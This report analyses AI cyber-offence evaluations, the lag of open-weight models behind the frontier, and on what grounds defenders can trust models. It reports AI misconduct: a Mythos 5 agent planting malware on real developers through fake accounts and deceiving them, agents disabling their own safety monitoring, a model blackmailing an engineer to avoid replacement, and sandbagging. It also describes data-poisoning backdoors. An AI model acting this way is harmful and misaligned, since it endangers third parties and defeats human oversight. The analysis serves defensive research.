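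Results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, suggest that the improvement was real. The range simulates a seven-step attack on industrial control equipment. The best models of February 2026 completed fewer than 1.5 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network before reaching the equipment, but the later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones leaves out most of what a defender does. Nobody watches the network, no security software blocks the model, and the model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, and a route to its goal is guaranteed to exist. A model that tries every password on every machine therefore scores as well as one that moves quietly. Most of the attackers in the study by Balassone and colleagues revealed themselves through that kind of noisy behaviour. The range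 is a reasonable way to compare attacking models, since they all get the same easy conditions, but it can't show whether a defended network would have stopped them.

### Doubling times

AISI also has a suite of nearly a hundred shorter tasks, such as taking apart a compiled program or breaking into a website. AI models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks.

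Percentages like these depend on how many hard tasks the suite contains. For a steadier measure, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. At the 4.7-month rate, Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would take almost two years to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every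 attempt about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at cyber tasks at the time.

These estimates are imprecise. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The estimates for the longest horizons depend on only six tasks, and the longest of those takes 12 hours, so the suite can no longer show how good the best models are. The token limit lowers models' success rates, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The February trend doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

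### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for office work, management and research, a dedicated machine for administrators, and security software on its computers. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for an attacker. The model's only instruction was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research network's administrator password.

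*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy test in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, solved it 11 times, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, solved it 12 times. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

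Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time and cost of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

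The network was less well protected than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that makes stored login secrets harder to steal, because it worked badly in the simulation. Updates from September 2026 onwards were missing. The security software was running, but no human or AI was there to respond to an intrusion.

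The National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. It still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

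In August, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) wrote in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". The claim was reasonable at the time, but the Zero Energy result a few months later weakens it. The result doesn't quite refute the claim, because the router mistake gave the models a start they should not have had. However, they still had no passwords and had to get past everything else.

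Other tests of GPT-6 Astra also found a large jump in capability. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on attacks against real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI measures an open-weight model's lag by giving it the same tests it has given closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It then finds the closed frontier model with the most similar results and counts the months between the two release dates. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

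The results differ between the short tasks and the 32-step attack:

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | At least 7 months |

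Both models were further behind on the long attack, where DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag may well exceed AISI's headline figure of seven months. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. The difference matters to defenders because their work includes both short tasks, such as closing an unused port, and long ones, such as tracing an intruder through weeks of logs. AISI gives the long attack less weight because its tests include only a few ranges, compared with 70 short tasks.

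The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, which is about 45 times as much. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender with thousands of systems to check may care more about price than about a few months of lag, if the cheaper model can do the job.

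Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so it is a mistake to compare models from different periods using one set of benchmarks. When a test is so old that all the good models score nearly 100%, they look equal even if they are not. AISI's short tasks, only 8 of which are at expert level, carry this risk.

Lag also depends on the tools around the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a flaw-finding system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, and it found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the system's hand-made parts, the model produced a crash for none of the nine and pointed to the right line for only two. AISI uses the same simple setup for each model and made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight ones,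 so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker or defender who builds good tools around an open-weight model may be less far behind the frontier than the measured lag, although owners of frontier models can build good tools too.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which it later released as an open-weight model. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

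On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished six and seven times. It averaged slightly more steps than Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, so its lag on this measure was about the same as AISI had found for other open-weight models.

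The gap was wider in exploit writing. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model has to make the program crash, then read and change its memory at will, and finally run arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The leading American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

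The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Closed models often refuse to write exploits, so a developer who relied on distillation would presumably have few good examples to train on.

There may be a simpler explanation for part of it. A small difference in reliability grows when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If a model has the same chance *p* of completing each of 32 steps, and can't recover from a failure, its chance of finishing is

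*p*^32.

A model that completes each step 93% of the time finishes about 10% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 98.5% of the time finishes about 62%. Those rates are close to the results for Kimi K3 and the best closed models. Real steps are not equally hard, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how two models can be nearly equal on single steps and far apart on whole attacks. A fairly small improvement could therefore take a weaker model from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

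Frontier models have improved since July. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The new score probably overstates the model's skill with unfamiliar flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical flaws, which might have appeared in its training data.

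Kimi K3 also shows why release dates are a limited measure of lag. AISI can date a lag only once an open-weight model has caught up with an earlier closed model. GLM-5.2's four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 was correct when GLM-5.2 came out in June, but that figure didn't reflect the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By July, Kimi K3 had not matched even the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI warns that the recent lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. If they took a year to do so, the measured lag at that level would be twelve months, however quickly they had caught up with earlier models.

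The National Cyber Security Centre assumes that open-weight models will keep up with the frontier at a lag of 4 to 6 months, a figure it takes from AISI's reporting. It expects them to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Counting from September 2026, that lag would put the first matching open-weight models between January and March 2027.

### From months to capability

A lag of six months means little until we know how much the frontier improves in six months. Suppose that the time horizon of frontier models doubles every *D* months, and that a weaker model reaches each level *L* months after the frontier does. In those *L* months the frontier doubles *L*/*D* times, so its time horizon is longer than the weaker model's by a factor of

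2^(*L*/*D*).

In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months for tasks that are mostly software. AISI has not published a new figure for cyber tasks since Mythos Preview broke its trend, so METR's is probably the best substitute. This table gives the factor for different lags at AISI's two estimates and METR's:

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
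|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 24 months | 8 | 34 | about 100 |

At METR's rate, if a model six months behind the frontier can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, a frontier model can reliably do tasks that take just over three hours. If that rate had held for two years, a bank with a two-year-old trusted model would be behind by a factor of about 100 in task length.

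The factor by which the frontier leads can grow while the lag shrinks, if the doubling time shrinks faster. If the lag is 8 months and frontier capability doubles every 8 months, the frontier is ahead by a factor of 2. If the lag falls to 5.5 months and the doubling time to 3.6 months, the factor rises to 2.9. A shorter lag therefore does not by itself show that the weaker models are catching up in capability.

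It is less clear whether the gap has grown. Eight months and five and a half months are the midpoints of AISI's lags for 2025 and 2026. Eight months was also AISI's first estimate of the doubling time, but its later estimate of 4.7 months covers most of the same period. If the later estimate is right for 2025, the frontier was already ahead by a factor of 3.3 that year, and a factor of 2.9 in 2026 would mean the gap had narrowed slightly. In that case, the gap would have grown only if the frontier's doubling time is now less than about 3.2 months. That is possible for cyber tasks, given how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend, but nobody has measured it.

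A threefold gap in task length doesn't mean three times as many break-ins, because the effect depends on the hardest step of the attack. If that step would take an expert 30 minutes, a model with a one-hour horizon and a model with a three-hour horizon will probably both manage it. If it would take two hours, usually only the stronger model will get through. Zero Energy is an extreme case, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got through and its successor always did. A defender therefore needs to know which side of such a threshold its own network is on, and can't work that out from the formula.

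### Attackers, defenders and trusted models

AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time. When a developer releases a stronger closed model, defenders with access can use it to find and fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit before an open-weight model catches up. After that, attackers can use the same capabilities without a provider monitoring them. A four-month lag is enough time to install a patch, even for the companies that Synack found took 38 days on average, but it is short for a hospital that has to replace equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues patches.

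A defender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has tools that trail the frontier by the same lag. A shorter lag is partly good news for that defender, because it gets a better model sooner.

The defender is furthest behind when the attacker is a model that its developer has not released. AISI counts from release dates, but developers use their models internally before that. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If such a model were three months ahead of any released model, a defender whose model was six months behind the released frontier would be nine months behind the attacker. At METR's rate, the gap would be a factor of about 5.7 instead of 3.2.

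Nobody has directly measured how far trusted models lag behind the frontier. The figures above don't measure it, because a model isn't trusted just because anyone can download it. To measure it, researchers would have to agree on what counts as good grounds for trust, find the most capable model that meets that standard, and work out when the frontier was last at that level. The lag could be close to that of open-weight models if recent ones met the standard, or far longer if only much weaker models did. For example, a lag of eighteen months would put the frontier ahead by a factor of 32 at METR's rate.

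## Whether weaker models are safer to trust

A defender might trust a model because it is too weak to deceive anyone, because it behaved well in tests, because the defender knows who made it and how, or because it runs on machines the defender controls. Weakness directly supports only the first of these reasons. It also makes control easier, since an ordinary organisation can run a small model on its own machines. But a defender can't tell from a model's weakness how it behaves or who might have tampered with it.

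### Four grounds for trust

The best reason to trust a weak model is that a model that can't plan a deception won't carry one out, whatever its aims. Redwood Research's tests try to show that a model lacks this ability. But a more capable model could fail such a test on purpose, because failing earns it trust. thezvi raises this objection in *Claude Opus 4.6*, about an Anthropic test of whether the model could judge how often to take harmful actions. In another Anthropic test, which gave models a harmful side task, earlier Claude models mentioned the task in their written reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this, though it did worse than earlier models in two other versions of the test.

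A model can be weaker than the frontier and still be able to deceive. AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. If the two are also equally good at deception, a defender can't rely on GLM-5.2 being too weak to try it. A defender that always uses models six months behind the frontier will eventually run one as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

Behavioural tests put a model in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. A bad result can be a reason not to release a model. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

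Good results are harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that scores can change with the arrangement of the answer options, and that a model may handle the first message well but not the fifth. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

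A weak model is probably less likely to recognise a test, so a good result is stronger evidence that it is safe. But older, weaker models don't always do well. In 84% of runs of a fictional scenario devised by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, blackmailed an engineer who was about to replace it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, believes that frontier models become more aligned with each generation. If he is right, an old model is more inclined to misbehave, even though it is less able to deceive its user.

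Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make the newest models safer to use. According to thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview can be both its most aligned model so far and the one whose failures are most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less.

A defender who knows who trained a model and on what data has some idea of who could have tampered with it, but still doesn't know what the training produced. OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, and their behaviour surprised the company. Developers also take much of their training data from the internet, where strangers can plant material.

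Running a model on isolated machines stops it from sending data to its maker and stops the maker from changing or withdrawing it. The defender can also record everything the model reads and writes. However, isolation does not prevent damage inside the defender's network when the model labels a malicious file as clean.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

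iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the worst case, in which a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise because keywords and network names happened to match. The agent created fake accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and submitted a bug fix containing hidden malware. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it and swapped in a new version of the malware while claiming to have corrected a mistake. The developer refused the code.

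The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. AISI did not name those five models, so outsiders can't tell whether they were weaker. If they were, the result supports the idea that weaker models are safer, but only weakly, because a model that oversteps in 5% of its runs would still have about a 10% chance of completing 44 independent runs without doing so.

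The test conditions made trouble more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. One agent judged in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario.

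OpenAI (2026) replied that the tests used reduced safeguards and did not reflect how its models behave in ordinary use. That is a fair point about ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring for defenders, because iTnews reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to the organisations in Project Glasswing without the safety classifiers it builds into Fable 5, the version on general sale. These classifiers mainly block harmful requests, so their absence helps explain why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it tried to deceive people.

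Anthropic planned to assess the AISI transcripts separately. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents from other tests, in which Claude models broke into real systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

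According to a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic first told Congress that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from this claim. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic said in its October share sale filing that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

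In the same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Most of these incidents look like overreach, in which agents ignored limits or deceived people while trying to finish their assigned tasks. A defender could have similar trouble with a frontier model told to remove an intruder by any means necessary. A model that deliberately helped the intruder would be worse, but these incidents are only weak evidence that this would happen.

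### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning skill at doing harm unnoticed. Anthropic therefore also treats limited ability as a reason for trust, even with its best models. It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

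METR's researchers broadly agreed with the rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

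The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing.

METR's reasoning supports trusting weaker models not to cause catastrophes, but it doesn't extend to smaller harms. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe unnoticed might still be able to mislead a hospital about a single flaw. This reassurance also weakens as models improve, though a defender who keeps an old model can keep relying on its limits.

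### Hidden backdoors in small models

Being bad at deception doesn't protect a model from tampering. Tampering can give it a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as a name. A backdoor requires no planning or awareness from the model, so a model that does badly on every test of its ability to deceive can still have one.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed how hard a backdoor can be to spot in training data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the resulting 5,000 "poisoned" examples contained a German word. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples, and it never answered in German, even when they mentioned Michael.

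Next they added 100,000 clean examples, in which the ordinary model had continued lists for other users or for nobody in particular. The copy they trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is easier to follow in a simplified form. Let *a* be how strongly the model learns to connect German with number lists, and *b* how strongly it learns to connect German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both a number list and the name, so those examples require only that

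*a* + *b* = 1.

Training on them alone tends to favour *a*, and a connection with number lists has no effect in a conversation about something else. The clean examples contain number lists but neither the name Michael nor any connection with German, so they push *a* to zero. *b* then has to be 1, which makes the name the trigger.

The researchers found a similar effect with bad behaviour as with harmless German answers. They trained the model on examples of cheating on small tasks, under an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. When all the examples showed cheating, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time under that instruction, roughly the same as before training. When only a fifth showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to about 16%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate barely changed.

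A defender would see nothing wrong by inspecting the poisoned number lists or by training a trial model on them. Testing the finished model would probably miss the backdoor too. If the trigger is one of 100,000 plausible words and the defender tries 1,000 of them at random, the chance of hitting it is 1%. In the cheating experiment, an instruction that resembled the trigger produced part of the effect, so near misses may sometimes help the defender detect the backdoor.

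These experiments show that a defender can't rule out a backdoor just because a model is small. Clarke and colleagues tested models with about four and eight billion parameters, so their results don't establish that small models are more prone to backdoors than large ones, and frontier models may have the same weakness. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV.

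Backdoors are especially worrying in cyber defence because attackers write much of what a defender's model reads. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in a file name or a comment. Without a trigger, an attacker can still try to manipulate the model with ordinary text. The agent in AISI's tests tried this without success. It hid instructions in its submission for any AI coding assistant that might review it, and it tried to get people's AI tools to run malicious code.

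Weaker models are probably easier to manipulate, but Cloudflare's test gives only patchy evidence, since misleading comments fooled one cheaper model but not another.

### Three models a defender might use

The four grounds for trust favour different models. The table applies them to an old model from a laboratory the defender considers reliable, a recent Chinese open-weight model, and a current frontier model the defender reaches over the internet.

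| Ground for trust | Old model from a known laboratory | Chinese open-weight model on the defender's servers | Current frontier model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little ability to deceive | Good, if the model is old enough | Doubtful for the best recent models | Weak, except perhaps against catastrophe |
| Behavioural tests | Results mean more, but may be worse | The defender can run its own tests | Many tests, which the model may recognise |
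| Known origin and training | Known maker, though usually not all the data | Known maker, whom the defender may distrust | Known maker, though usually not all the data |
| Control over where it runs | Full, if the weights are available | Full | Very little |

The case for trust is strongest for an old model that the defender can download, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS models from 2025. If the defender can reach an old model only through its developer's interface, the developer can withdraw it. Old models are also less capable than newer ones, and the gap grows as they age.

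The Chinese open-weight model is the hardest to judge. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of such models a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

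A model's origin is a reason to consider who might have wanted to plant a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that anyone did. A Chinese hospital could raise the same concern about an American model. Clarke and colleagues make the concern somewhat more serious by showing that a backdoor could get past someone who examined the suspicious training data in isolation. Anyone who alters and republishes an open-weight model could also add a backdoor, so a defender also needs to know where its copy came from.

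Running GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on isolated servers addresses the risk that it sends secrets abroad, but a backdoor could still make it ignore certain files. How much harm that could do depends on how the model is used. Hugging Face's staff could check GLM-5.2's output against the logs, so to cause harm a backdoor would have had to hide something they couldn't find any other way. A bank that let the same model dismiss alerts on its own would be much more exposed.

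A defender using the frontier model has to rely mostly on its developer, which tests the model far more thoroughly than any customer could and can monitor its use. But Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK. It also says that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight. For many defenders, the practical answer is to use such a model only where they can check its output.

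### Defending with a copy of the attacker

A defender may learn that the intruder in its network is a frontier model acting on its own, and that the best model it can buy is the same one. Whether the defender can rely on that copy probably depends on where the attacker got its goal.

The goal might come from the attacker's task. The agents in AISI's tests and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to solve challenges. A copy defending a network would not have that reason to help them. Related models are also not always loyal to one another. In an experiment that ITmedia describes, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, and Mythos 5 shut down one of its rivals.

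By contrast, agents with the same task sometimes helped each other. In AISI's tests, a Mythos 5 agent published its own account details so that other agents in the exercise could use them, and later agents did. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. A shared task was apparently enough to make an unfamiliar agent's help useful, even across developers. These few cases come from artificial settings, but they suggest that a copy's instructions matter at least as much as its identity.

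The goal might instead come from training, in which case every copy would probably have it. Anthropic distinguishes this "pervasive" misalignment from the kind that appears only in certain contexts, and considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe form that nobody has noticed. But an attack is a reason to reconsider that assessment.

Suppose that one model in a hundred has a hostile goal from training, and that such a model attacks in half of the situations where it could. Suppose that other models attack in 1% of those situations, because of something peculiar to the task. Once a model has attacked, the chance that it has the hostile goal is

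(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01),

or about 34%, up from 1%. The figures are made up, but an attack should always make a defender more suspicious of the attacker's copies. A model from another developer would be much less affected, unless the two had similar training.

We can only guess how such a copy would behave. It might leave the attacker's most important actions out of its analysis while reporting everything else correctly. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule this out when GPT-5.6 Sol investigated agents that included copies of itself. A copy with the hostile goal might instead treat the attacker as a rival and report it.

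A copy of the attacker's model could fail as a defender even if it has no hostile goal. The attacker could test messages on itself to find ones the copy would believe, then leave them in the logs. If the attacker's model has a backdoor, the copy has it too. Training might also pass on problems. Clarke and colleagues note that the number lists carry a trait only between models that share a starting point. A defender's model trained on text from an attacker of the same family might therefore pick up some of the attacker's habits, although nobody has shown this happening in a real network.

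A defender that knows which model is attacking should probably give the work that is hardest to check, such as deciding which alerts to ignore, to a model from a different family, even a somewhat weaker one. A copy of the attacking model can still look for flaws, since a crash test will confirm a memory flaw regardless of which model reports it. If the defender doesn't know which model is attacking, as Hugging Face didn't, it can have two models from different developers read the same logs and send their disagreements to a person. This method will miss anything that both models overlook or that the attacker has manipulated both into ignoring.

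## Pressure on defenders to depend on frontier models

A defender who can't tell whether a frontier model is trustworthy could decide not to use it, or to use it only where simple tools can check its work. Competition may take that choice away. Attackers gain from each new model, so a defender who waits for proof of trustworthiness is exposed in the meantime. Insurers, regulators and competition with rivals also favour organisations that adopt the model early. Once staff have learned to work with the model and built systems around it, removing it would do more harm than keeping it, so the defender depends on it even though nobody has shown it to be trustworthy.

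### The cost of waiting

New capabilities reach attackers quickly. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By late July, Kimi K3 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers keep near-frontier models whatever happens to defenders' access.

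But a better model helps some attackers more than others. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI campaigns observed up to August 2026 relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A better model can help attackers find these openings faster, but defenders can close them without any model.

The risk of waiting to adopt a new frontier model depends on which model the attacker has. AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A defender who tests each new frontier model for three months before using it would therefore still be one to four months ahead of attackers with open-weight models. If the attacker already has the new frontier model, the defender would spend those three months using a weaker one.

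However, three months of testing wouldn't prove the model trustworthy, because the most convincing tests work only on models too weak to deceive anyone. A defender who insists on equally good evidence about a frontier model may still be waiting when its successor comes out, so waiting for proof is hard to sustain.

A defender can use a model without trusting it. A company that wouldn't let a new model dismiss alerts can still have it look for memory flaws on the day it comes out, because the company can confirm each flaw by checking whether it crashes the program. The company can also keep older models for much of its work. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting logs, writing detection rules, prioritising patches and reviewing code don't need a frontier model. But they call a weaker capability "a floor, not parity", because a lasting gap between attackers' and defenders' models would add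 to the advantages attackers already have.

### Pressure from governments and the market

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, published a joint call to business leaders. They predict in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models will transform attack and defence within months. They write that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that "defenders must do the same". They warn that leaders who delay will face growing and avoidable risk.

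This is official pressure on defenders to adopt AI, but it isn't a rule and it doesn't single out frontier models. The agencies don't offer access to a model or say how people should check a model's work. Their five practical steps are to reduce outside access to systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for incidents. An organisation can do all of these with classical tools. The agencies also say resilience can't depend on a single technology, which is advice against the kind of dependence that competition might produce.

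Companies also have a financial reason to adopt AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. This may persuade boards, but it is weak evidence that frontier models save money. The study covers many kinds of automation, and organisations that can afford it probably have better security in other ways.

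Insurers might offer cheaper cover to firms that use AI to watch their networks, and charge more to firms that let an unreliable model shut down machines. It is too early to assume that insurers will push customers towards frontier models.

### Differential access

Developers have responded to the competition with attackers by giving selected defenders stronger models, or fewer restrictions, than the public gets, a policy called differential access. A developer might release low-risk capabilities to everyone, riskier ones to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and the most dangerous ones to only a few organisations. It would normally favour defenders who can keep the model secure and whose work protects many others, such as a company that maintains widely used software.

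Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners using Mythos Preview to search their own code. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners worked with outside specialists to triage what the model found.

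Two hundred organisations are a tiny share of those that need defending. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a larger scheme with three levels of access (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*) and moved Glasswing's members to the highest level (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

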